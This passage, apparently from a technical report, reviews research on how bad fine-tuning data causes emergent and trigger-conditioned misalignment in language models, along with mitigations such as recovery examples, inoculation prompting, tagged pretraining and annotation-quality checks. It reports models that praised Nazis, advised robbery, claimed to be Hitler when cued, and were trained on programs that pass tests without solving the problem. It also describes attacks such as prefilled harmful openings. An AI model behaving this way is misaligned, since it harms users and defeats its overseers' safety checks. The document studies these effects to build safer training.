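In the experiments above, training on harmful answers led to more harmful answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger result from an earlier study, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases like this,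 where a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour across many subjects.

One of Betley's control conditions also used insecure code, but the user asked for it for educational purposes. Models trained on this version showed no emergent misalignment in the original tests, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. It seems to matter that the original answers put users at risk without their knowledge.

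In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI extended the earlier work. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each type of answer in each field. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

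Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for annotation teams, because their reviewers will catch an absurd answer far more often than a plausible one. Some of this difference in misalignment may come from the grading, though, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more satirical or absurd replies, which the grading excluded as incoherent.

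The OpenAI team also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment can't be just a loss of refusals. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, so it doesn't depend on copying a bad response word by word.

### Persona features

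To explain the spread, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, each of which tends to be active for one kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested whether changing each one changed the model's behaviour.

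The most important feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features were linked to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. When the model is fine-tuned on bad car advice, making a malicious or sarcastic character more active is an easy way to lower the loss. But that character has other habits, so the model also gives bad advice about money. The steering results are good evidence that these features help cause the behaviour, though they don't rule out other causes.

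*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) trained one model on bad data from four fields and, as a control, another on harmless data of the same amount and variety. The harmless data produced about 90% of the raw internal shift that the bad data did. A large internal shift after fine-tuning may therefore reflect little more than varied training data. OpenAI's result is less vulnerable to this problem because its toxic persona feature separated the misaligned models from those trained on correct answers.

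The OpenAI team then looked for a threshold by varying the proportion of wrong answers in a dataset of 6,000 items. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) or 75% of the code answers (4,500 examples) were bad. These numbers are much larger than Qi and colleagues needed to break a model's refusals. But Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues warn that 25% is not a safe lower limit. The toxic persona feature had already become more active at 5% bad data, when their behavioural tests still measured no misalignment.

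Repairing the model took much less data. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Good examples from another field seem to suppress the broad misalignment without undoing the narrow habit that caused it.

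### How good examples can hide the damage

Dubiński and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt that training on harmless conversation fully repairs a model trained on unsafe examples. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests for emergent misalignment, but they gave misaligned answers again when asked to respond in a format that resembled code.

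The same thing happened when they mixed the good and bad data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary test questions when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture. With the code-like format, its rate was 22.3% when 20% of the training data was insecure code and 25.0% when 90% was. GPT-4.1's rates for the same two mixtures were 31.2% and 43.3%. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up only 5% of the data.

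Dubiński's team call this *conditional misalignment*, because it appears only when the prompt resembles the bad examples in some way. The resemblance can be loose. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe. The model behaved well on general questions, but when a prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Betley's educational control has a similar weakness, since GPT-4.1 trained on it misbehaved when a test question also mentioned an educational purpose.

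Two other studies found that harmless data doesn't reliably remove the problem. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 14B with bad medical data and a trigger in the prompt. At every proportion of harmless data tested, at most 0.5% of answers were misaligned without the trigger, compared with 18.5% to 22.8% with it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) added unrelated conversations to bad financial, medical or sports data. This reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but never eliminated it, and the subject of the bad data mattered far more than the mixing.

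These results look inconsistent with OpenAI's, where misalignment appeared on ordinary questions once a quarter of the health answers were wrong. The good examples may explain the difference. OpenAI mixed right and wrong answers to the same kind of question, so the model could not easily tell from the prompt which kind would follow. In the mixture of code and conversation, it always could. If this explanation is right, an ordinary test is more likely to reveal the effects of errors scattered randomly through a dataset than of errors concentrated in one subject, language or format, which can remain hidden until a user's prompt happens to share that feature.

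### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains no harmful answers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of replies with the worst harm score rose from about 5% to 32% with Alpaca and 24% with Dolly. For Llama 2, it rose from under 1% to 16% with Alpaca and 12% with Dolly. Adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to about 20–22%.

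Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that refusals are more fragile when the safety data resembles the data used in later training. They trained a pretrained Llama 2 7B on general instruction data and 5,000 safety examples, using the model's internal representations to choose examples that were either similar or dissimilar to a later dataset. After further training on Alpaca, 44.7% of replies were harmful with the similar safety data and 39.7% with the dissimilar data. When the later dataset was conversation summaries, the figures were 39.0% and 35.7%.

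These gaps are small. Hsiung's team report a difference of up to 10.33 points, which matches an Alpaca run that also added safety examples to the later training. In some cases the pattern reversed, as when the model with the *dissimilar* safety data was slightly worse after training on 100 harmful examples, at 69.7% compared with 67.0%. The amount of safety data seems to matter at least as much as similarity. With the full set of about 7,700 safety examples, the rate of harmful replies after Alpaca training was 32.3%, lower than with either selection of 5,000. A team that can get more good safety examples should probably add them before worrying about similarity.

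In the study's most worrying result, a model trained on 100 harmless examples that closely resembled one another gave harmful replies 69.7% of the time, even with the full safety set in its training data. The rate after training on 100 openly harmful examples was 64.0%, so the content of the examples can't be the only thing that matters.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, offer an explanation for some of this damage. A model trained on a harmful answer learns to answer a request it would previously have refused. A harmless example can teach the same change if the model tends to refuse the question, perhaps because it sounds dangerous, and the training data answers it helpfully. The model may then refuse less often in general. The researchers call this *safety offset learning*.

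They tested it with harmless questions that they had reworded to make refusal more likely, paired with ordinary answers. A safety classifier flagged none of the examples. A judge model then rated the fine-tuned models' replies to AdvBench's harmful prompts from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help):

| Model | Ordinary harmless data | Harmless questions the model tended to refuse | Harmful data |
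|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The ordinary data, a cleaned version of Alpaca, did almost no damage here, unlike in Qi's experiments. The models, amount of data and training settings all differed, so we can't conclude that newer models are immune.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from four small datasets that pair the same 100 answers with differently worded questions. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions in the four sets. After training, its harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 in the same order. Since only the wording varied, it must account for the difference, although each figure comes from a single training run.

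In a separate experiment, high initial refusal wasn't enough for the change to spread to harmful requests. It spread only when the model couldn't recognise the reworded questions by a simple surface cue. The researchers also paired the reworded questions with refusals to check that safety would then survive, but the resulting models also refused between 66.5% and 100% of ordinary harmless requests, so this control was inconclusive.

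Diluting the damaging examples with harmless ones gave mixed results. Replacing half of a dataset of 1,000 damaging examples with ordinary instructions reduced the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 94% to 15%. But keeping all 1,000 and adding 1,000 summaries or maths problems left the share at 86% or 81%, respectively. Damaging examples made up half of each mixture, so their percentage alone can't explain the different results. The larger mixtures contained twice as many damaging examples, and their harmless examples looked less like the damaging ones. Either difference could be the reason.

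This complicates the advice to train on harmless look-alikes. Those examples also teach a model to answer questions it currently refuses, which is why they reduce needless refusals. Dropping them would be a mistake, since the damage in these experiments was greatest when such examples made up nearly the whole dataset and no refusals of dangerous requests accompanied them. Manacá's final safety stage combined helpful answers with refusals, and the resulting model still refused nearly all dangerous prompts. A team should train on look-alikes and refusals together rather than train on look-alikes alone in a final stage.

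### From attacks to annotation errors

The experiments that produced the most alarming figures differ from ordinary annotation in two ways. They began with a model that had already finished its safety training, and they fine-tuned it on data that was entirely or largely bad. In a normal safety dataset, mistakes sit among thousands of good answers, and the model learns from all of them together. Five of the studies tested some form of dilution in enough detail to compare:

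| Study | Model before the bad data | Bad examples | Good examples in the mixture | Safe answers to dangerous requests included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ham and colleagues, mixed training | No safety training | 100 to 500 harmful answers | Maths problems and 1,000 safety items | Yes |
| Qi and colleagues | Safety-trained | 100 harmful answers | 10 to 100 safety examples | Yes |
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Safety-trained | Wrong health advice or insecure code | Correct answers to similar questions | No |
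| Dubiński and colleagues | Safety-trained | Insecure code or poisonous recipes | General conversations or safe recipes | No |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Safety-trained | Answers to harmless questions the model tended to refuse | Ordinary instructions, summaries or maths | No |

Only the mixed training by Ham's team closely resembles a safety dataset with errors. It included 100 harmful answers and at most 1,000 refusals, so at least 9% of the answers to dangerous requests were harmful, yet the rate of harmful replies rose only from 0.9% to 2.0%. This is reassuring, but it is one experiment on one 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers didn't look for conditional misalignment.

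The results also suggest that a team should calculate its error rate among answers to dangerous requests, not across the whole dataset. In Ham's experiments, 900 maths problems did little to offset 100 harmful answers, whereas a similar number of safety items did a great deal. Zhang and colleagues' tests of DataRx fit this pattern. Adding a few randomly chosen BeaverTails examples to ordinary tasks left Llama 3 much less safe than adding no safety data. These noisy examples were a tiny part of the dataset but nearly all of its training data on dangerous requests. This result is probably the best evidence of the harm that real annotation errors can do, because nobody designed the examples as an attack.

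Suppose a team follows the Chinese standard's recommendation of 200 items for each of 31 risks, and 2% of its 6,200 answers are unsafe. The set then contains 124 unsafe answers, more than Qi and colleagues used, but also 49 safe answers for each unsafe one. If the unsafe answers are scattered at random and the model learns from the whole set at once, they are likely to have only a small effect on its refusals.

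If one confused annotator wrote most of them, the same 124 errors could make up more than half the answers about a single risk. The model could then learn to refuse requests about every risk except that one, and its average score on a general safety test would barely change. No study in the table tested that exact case, but something close to it happened with the fish recipes. The error rate for each risk, language and annotator is therefore much more informative than an overall rate of 2%.

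Real errors also tend to be milder than the harmful answers in these experiments. An annotator is more likely to miss a hint or an over-detailed explanation than complete instructions for a crime. Milder errors should do less damage to refusals, but OpenAI's results with subtly wrong advice are a reason not to rely on that. Nearly all of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about unsafe positive examples in preference pairs, where the effect also depends on the negative example.

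*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites some evidence from realistic data, a finding by Xiao and Aranguri (2026) that filtering "production" datasets reduced misalignment after the later stages of training. If their result holds up, the bad examples already in such datasets do enough harm to be worth finding.

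## When unsafe text is put in training data on purpose

Several training methods deliberately use unsafe text, either to make a model safer or to limit what it learns from bad data. These methods raise the question of how far the requirement for clean positive examples should extend to the rest of a dataset.

### Negative examples and a second Chinese standard

Negative examples are the most familiar case. They train a model to produce similar responses less often, according to a note in GB/T 45674-2025, which is probably why clause 8.3(a) of the standard allows risk content in them. The appendix names the risk in each unsafe negative example, such as intellectual property infringement in the piracy answer.

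Unsafe negative examples can teach a model to suppress harmful passages, which refusals alone don't teach and harmless negative examples don't contain. Kumar and colleagues measured how strongly preference training suppressed each token of 200 rejected responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, well past the opening words, average suppression was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with their staged version.

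But another standard published on the same day seems to forbid such text. Clause 6.2 of the Standardization Administration of China's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652-2025, 2025) requires providers to filter fine-tuning data until it contains no known risk content. The standard defines fine-tuning data as all data used for fine-tuning, such as prompts and annotated data. The risk content in a negative example is known because an annotator put it there or labelled it.

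The assessment rules don't settle the matter. In one check, an assessor samples at least 10% of the filtered data or 1,000 items and should find no known risk content. Another check requires at least 96% of a manual sample and 98% of an automated sample to be clean. Suppose 3% of a dataset is preference pairs with unsafe negative examples and the rest is clean. It would probably pass the manual check but fail the automated one if the software caught every pair. It would almost certainly fail the check that allows no risk content.

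A literal reading of clause 6.2 would require a team to delete every unsafe negative example. It would also remove much of the safety data, because clause 8.3(a) of the annotation standard refers to risk content *in the prompt*, and a filter that deleted dangerous requests would also delete the refusals paired with them. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, especially since many of them worked on both standards.

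Another reading would allow negative examples because they serve the same purpose as filtering. GB/T 45652 elsewhere requires measures that make it harder to induce a model to generate risk content, and negative examples do this. However, the same clause gives filtering as its example of such a measure, and this reading would allow almost any unsafe text that a team described as safety data.

The most sensible reading is that clause 6.2 covers text that providers collect from websites, users and other organisations, while GB/T 45674 covers the negative examples that annotators make on purpose. This reading avoids a conflict between the two standards, but it is uncertain because clause 6.2 also mentions annotated data and neither standard refers to the other. A team that has to pass an assessment should keep its negative examples in a separate, labelled file and agree with the assessor beforehand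 on how to count them.

### Recovery examples

A negative example makes an unsafe answer less likely, while a *recovery example* trains the model to stop partway through one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed recovery examples in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, after finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

Researchers gave 330 harmful requests to a version of Llama 2 7B that had only been pretrained, and 68.6% of its responses were harmful. When they started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore seem safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Conversely, when they started the safety-trained version's responses with five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

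Ordinary training data does little to correct this. People don't naturally write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, which by that stage nearly always open with a refusal.

A recovery example consists of a dangerous request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recovery}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, h_{\le k})\right]$$

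The harmful tokens appear only as context, to the right of the bar. The training software leaves them out of the loss sum, just as it leaves out the user's prompt in ordinary fine-tuning. The model learns what to write after a harmful opening but isn't trained to write the opening itself.

If the training software is set to compute the loss on every token in the assistant's turn, as is usual, it will also train the model to produce the harmful opening. The model could then learn to give part of a harmful answer and apologise afterwards.

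Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 on 256 sets of requests, harmful answers and refusals. Half the time, the training example was an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained the model on its own answers to harmless instructions, to preserve its usual behaviour. The table shows how often attacks produced harmful answers.

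| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Response started with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Response started with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string of text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's quality on ordinary instructions hardly changed. Its win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement was greatest against the attacks most like the training examples. The model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful answers.

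Later methods handle a bad start differently. In *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), the model can produce a special token that discards everything it has written so far and restarts the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses information already present in the model's activations. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless responses much more clearly than the activations at the last token the model had written.

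Under clause 8.3(a), a recovery example breaks the rule if a team stores the harmful opening in the response field, but passes if the team stores the same words with the prompt, because the response is then a clean refusal. With the right settings, training is identical in both cases, so whether the example passes depends on the file format and not on what the model learns.

### Inoculation prompting

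*Inoculation prompting* trains the model to reproduce the bad response. Before training, developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the prompt, and they leave it out when they use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but often still in capitals, so it had learned to use capitals from the data without learning to reply in Spanish.

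Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model's general behaviour to change. This fits the fact that fine-tuning pushes hardest on the tokens to which a model assigns the lowest probability. The meaning of the instruction also matters. A description of the model's coding faults reduced emergent misalignment (the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated subjects), but a similarly worded description that left out the faults didn't.

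The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of insecure code. But when the instruction was absent, the models still showed the narrow behaviour in the training data, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the instruction described general malice rather than the specific fault.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used more specific instructions in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen 2 7B entirely on programs that passed the one visible test without solving the problem. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. They also trained a model on toxic but persuasive replies from Reddit. With four of the five instructions to be rude or harassing, its later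 replies were less toxic than those of a model trained on unchanged prompts and given a safety instruction only at test time.

Instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better, which gives developers a way to choose among them. The method is still fragile. An instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when the researchers changed "behave" to "respond". Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when asked to, and one of these also complied with more harmful requests in general.

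That last problem makes inoculation a poor fit for answers to dangerous requests. In the insecure-code data, the user never asked for a security flaw, so the added instruction explains why the answer contains one. But a security-risk prompt already asks for the harmful content. Adding an instruction to be harmful and then rewarding a harmful answer trains the model to obey the kind of prompt an attacker might write. Inoculation makes more sense for ordinary task data with faults that a team can describe but can't practically remove.

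### When the instruction becomes a trigger

An inoculated model can behave badly again when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the format of the 90 questions. They also trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never showed the behaviour without a system prompt, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some of the models claimed to be Hitler even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

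The results varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation instruction contained the behaviour much better, and the behaviour returned only with very similar prompts. In a more concerning experiment, models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers when the system prompt merely told them to be truth-seeking. The original model and one trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers with that prompt.

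Training a model on its own responses instead of another model's sometimes reduces misalignment. Dubiński's team instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction included. When they used that instruction again, 11.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Similar or opposite instructions no longer caused misalignment. The approach also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. The results have practical importance because, according to Dubiński's team, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning.

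A later paper, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when the internal activations they produce are closer to those from the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that using an invented word doesn't avoid the problem. Researchers put a "quarantine" token in the training instructions, and every prompt they tested that contained it increased misalignment. Negating the instruction often failed to prevent this. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) examines a possible remedy, restoring the instruction after inoculation and training the model to answer as it would without it.

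### Tagged unsafe text in pretraining

Developers can also label unsafe text during pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a marker for potentially unsafe content at about 5% of token positions, chosen at random, in harmful web pages and never in safe text. The model still learned to predict the harmful text, but it also learned to predict the marker near it.

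When the model writes, the software keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each one. It discards the half where the marker is most likely, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data, gave them the usual instruction and safety training, and then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems. This last step weakens refusals, so it tests how well the earlier training lasts. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

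| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, with markers and the modified search | 8.4% |

Removing unsafe text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think it failed to learn how to handle subjects it had never seen. But most of the improvement in the table came from rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, which needn't contain risk content. The last row also combines the markers with a different way of generating text, so we can't tell from it how much the markers achieve on their own. Adding markers only during fine-tuning was much less effective, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

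The best time to add this material depends on how developers generate text with the model. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, started adding it after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or not at all. With ordinary text generation, models that saw only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest before instruction training, and those that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe. With the search that avoids the marker, adding the material from the start worked best. Models that started later also saw less of the material, although seeing more of it didn't consistently make models safer.

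If a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone who runs the model can leave out the search. Harmful pages that the classifier misses also go into pretraining without a marker. A Chinese provider would face a legal complication as well, because GB/T 45652 requires illegal and unhealthy information to be filtered out of pretraining data, and marking the text leaves it in. Rewriting the text as a safe explanation would be easier to reconcile with that requirement.

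### What the rule should cover

These methods suggest a more precise rule: training must not reward unsafe text in an ordinary context. Clause 8.3(a) is right to rule out unsafe fine-tuning responses and positive examples, because training makes both more likely in reply to a normal prompt. It is also right to allow unsafe negative examples. The harmful opening of a recovery example is acceptable too, as long as the loss excludes it.

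Inoculation and tagging need more caution. Both are meant to train the model to produce unsafe text only in a special context, but experiments with inoculation show that the model can also produce it elsewhere. A team should use these methods only when it can't get clean data, and should test the model with prompts that resemble the special context.

This rule also covers a case that clause 8.3(a) leaves unclear. The standard lets annotators rank several responses instead of choosing one positive and one negative example. If the two lowest-ranked responses are both unsafe, the higher-ranked one still becomes a positive example when the software turns the ranking into pairs. The team should drop that pair, even if the top-ranked response is a good refusal.

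There is a serious case for banning unsafe text altogether. A reviewer can check a file for unsafe text without knowing anything about the training software, but has to inspect the software to know what the loss rewards. If somebody swaps the columns for positive and negative examples, a useful dataset trains the model to produce the unsafe text. If another team reuses inoculated data and removes the strange instruction at the top, it is left with the original harmful dataset. With harmless but unhelpful negative examples, the same mistakes would make the model less useful but not dangerous.

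Unsafe text can also harm people if someone steals or leaks it, even if no model is trained on it. GB/T 45674 recommends but doesn't require isolated storage for safety data, and its assessment method doesn't check for it. GB/T 45652 requires encryption or similar protection when data is transferred, but it also requires backups, which create more copies to protect.

These are good reasons to keep as little unsafe text as possible, but not to ban it. The risk of a leak depends on what the text would let a reader do, so a team can store a fake list of piracy sites but should delete a plausible method for spreading a virus. For less severe risks, a team can record in each item whether training should raise, lower or ignore the probability of the text, and have the software stop if its settings don't match that record. A team that can't make that check should use harmless negative examples and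 ordinary refusals, though its model may then be easier to push past the first few words of a refusal.

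## Checking a batch of data and the model trained on it

Written rules help only if somebody checks that annotators follow them. GB/T 45674, the Standardization Administration of China's annotation standard, splits annotation and checking among four roles. The executor writes or ranks responses, and the reviewer checks them for quality and safety. If executors disagree, or somebody disputes a result, the arbitrator makes the final decision. The supervisor samples everybody's work and deals with problems such as data leaks. Nobody can be both executor and reviewer on the same task, and everyone has to pass an exam before starting.

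Every safety item needs approval from at least one reviewer. If a check reveals a fault, the team corrects the item and records the old and new text, who wrote each version and when. Somebody then checks the correction before it goes into the dataset. These records let the team trace a bad answer to an annotator and look at what else that person wrote.

The assessment method in the companion standard, GB/T 45654, calls for manual review of all safety data ("full-volume" in CSET's translation), so software can help the reviewer but can't replace them. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a collection of safety ratings by a large and varied group of people, reports that raters took a median of two minutes per conversation. At that speed, one person could review 6,200 items in about five weeks.

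### The 5% rule

Under GB/T 45674, the team must void a batch if more than 5% of its safety items fail the safety check. For 6,200 items, the limit is 310 failures.

The clause doesn't specify whether to count failures before or after corrections. Counting them before makes more sense, because no item can enter the dataset without a reviewer's approval. On this reading, a batch over the limit suggests that the annotators misunderstood the rules, in which case the reviewer has probably missed other mistakes too. If a batch is below the limit, the team corrects the failures and keeps the rest.

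Suppose 186 of the 6,200 answers (3%) are unsafe, and the reviewer misses one in ten of them. The reviewer catches about 167, and the batch passes with about 19 unsafe answers still in it. If these are scattered among thousands of good answers, they will probably do little damage. A second reviewer who also missed one in ten would leave only about two, if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. In practice, the second reviewer is more likely to miss an answer that the first one missed.

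Under the rule, careless review makes a batch more likely to pass. If 6% of the answers are unsafe (372), a reviewer who misses one in ten finds about 335, and the team has to void the batch. A reviewer who misses one in five finds only 298, so the batch passes with 74 unsafe answers still in it. An overly strict reviewer can cause the opposite problem. If 3% of the answers are unsafe (186), a reviewer who catches 167 of them but also rejects 3% of the good answers would report about 348 failures, and the team would have to void a fairly good batch.

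A team therefore needs to know how often its reviewers miss things. It can add 100 known faults to a reviewer's queue, count how many the reviewer catches, and then remove them all. If the reviewer misses ten, the true miss rate is probably between 5% and 18%. Working times can also help identify unreliable reviewers. Aroyo and colleagues discarded the ratings of 19 of their 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

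The standard doesn't fix the size of a batch, but it is better to make each risk its own batch. Suppose all 200 answers about one risk are unsafe and the other 6,000 answers are fine. A single batch of 6,200 passes, and a reviewer who misses one in ten unsafe answers leaves 20 in the data, all about the same risk. If each risk is its own batch, the 200 failures exceed the limit of ten for a batch that size, and the team has to redo that risk from scratch.

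### Functional data and random samples

For functional data, the standard requires only a manual spot check of each batch. If the checkers find inaccurate content, the team annotates it again. If they find any illegal or harmful content, the team voids the whole batch.

The spot check's limit of one bad item is much lower than the 5% limit for safety items because one unsafe answer in a spot check suggests that there are more among the items nobody has read. A reviewer has read every safety item and can remove the failures one by one.

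Neither standard sets the number of functional items to check in each batch, which is a weakness. If 1% of the answers are faulty, a random sample of 200 misses all of them about 13% of the time, since $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. If 0.1% are faulty, the sample misses them all 82% of the time. A sample of 200 with no faulty answers rules out only fault rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. A batch of 100,000 functional items could therefore pass the check and still contain well over a thousand unsafe answers.

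Because finding a single fault voids the batch, a team with a deadline also has an incentive to keep the sample small. Whoever ordered the data should therefore set the sample size in advance. If 1% of the items are faulty, the checkers need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one fault.

Simple random samples are also poor at revealing errors that cluster. Suppose one annotator got half of the 200 answers about one risk wrong, so that 100 of the 6,200 safety items are faulty. A random sample of 200 would contain about three of them, which looks like a tolerable error rate of 1.6%. If the checkers instead drew ten items from each of the 31 risks, about five of the ten for that risk would be faulty, which would be hard to miss. Sampling by language or by annotator works the same way.

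### Disagreement and what arbitration hides

This arithmetic depends on people agreeing about which answers are faulty, and often they don't. In the DICES study, Aroyo and colleagues kept the work of 104 raters, who all judged the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

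Google's in-house safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority view on 34% of the conversations. The experts marked 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority thought they were safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for agreement among the raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

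These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement in an ordinary batch. Aroyo and colleagues chose provocative conversations, and the experts, who write the company's rating guidelines, may have applied distinctions the raters didn't know about. But the problem extends beyond one dataset. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected 31,980 ratings of AI-generated images, also reports an agreement of 0.24.

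Arbitration catches only some of these cases, because the arbitrator sees an item only when annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators would pass an answer that an expert would reject. Two annotators would both pass it 49% of the time, and in those cases the arbitrator would never see it.

When an item does reach the arbitrator, the decision settles the label but doesn't explain why the annotators disagreed. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons: an annotator may have misunderstood the task, the rule may be unclear, or people may hold different values. To tell these apart, they trained a simple, readable model on each DICES rater's labels and compared its rules with those of a model trained on the expert labels.

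Some raters misunderstood the task and marked replies unsafe because the *user* wrote something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The guidelines didn't clearly settle either case. Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters marked unsafe and raters with a high school education or less marked safe. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using such patterns to predict what any individual will think.

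Misunderstandings call for training, unclear rules need rewriting, and differences in values require someone to decide whose view should count. GB/T 45674 already requires a record of every arbitration, so a team could add the reason for the disagreement to each record with very little extra work. If the same question keeps coming back, the team should change the rule instead of asking the arbitrator to settle it again.

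Hiring experts to arbitrate doesn't remove the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses about mental health were appropriate. They disagreed because they worked from different clinical frameworks, so a single psychiatrist's verdict may mostly reflect one school of thought.

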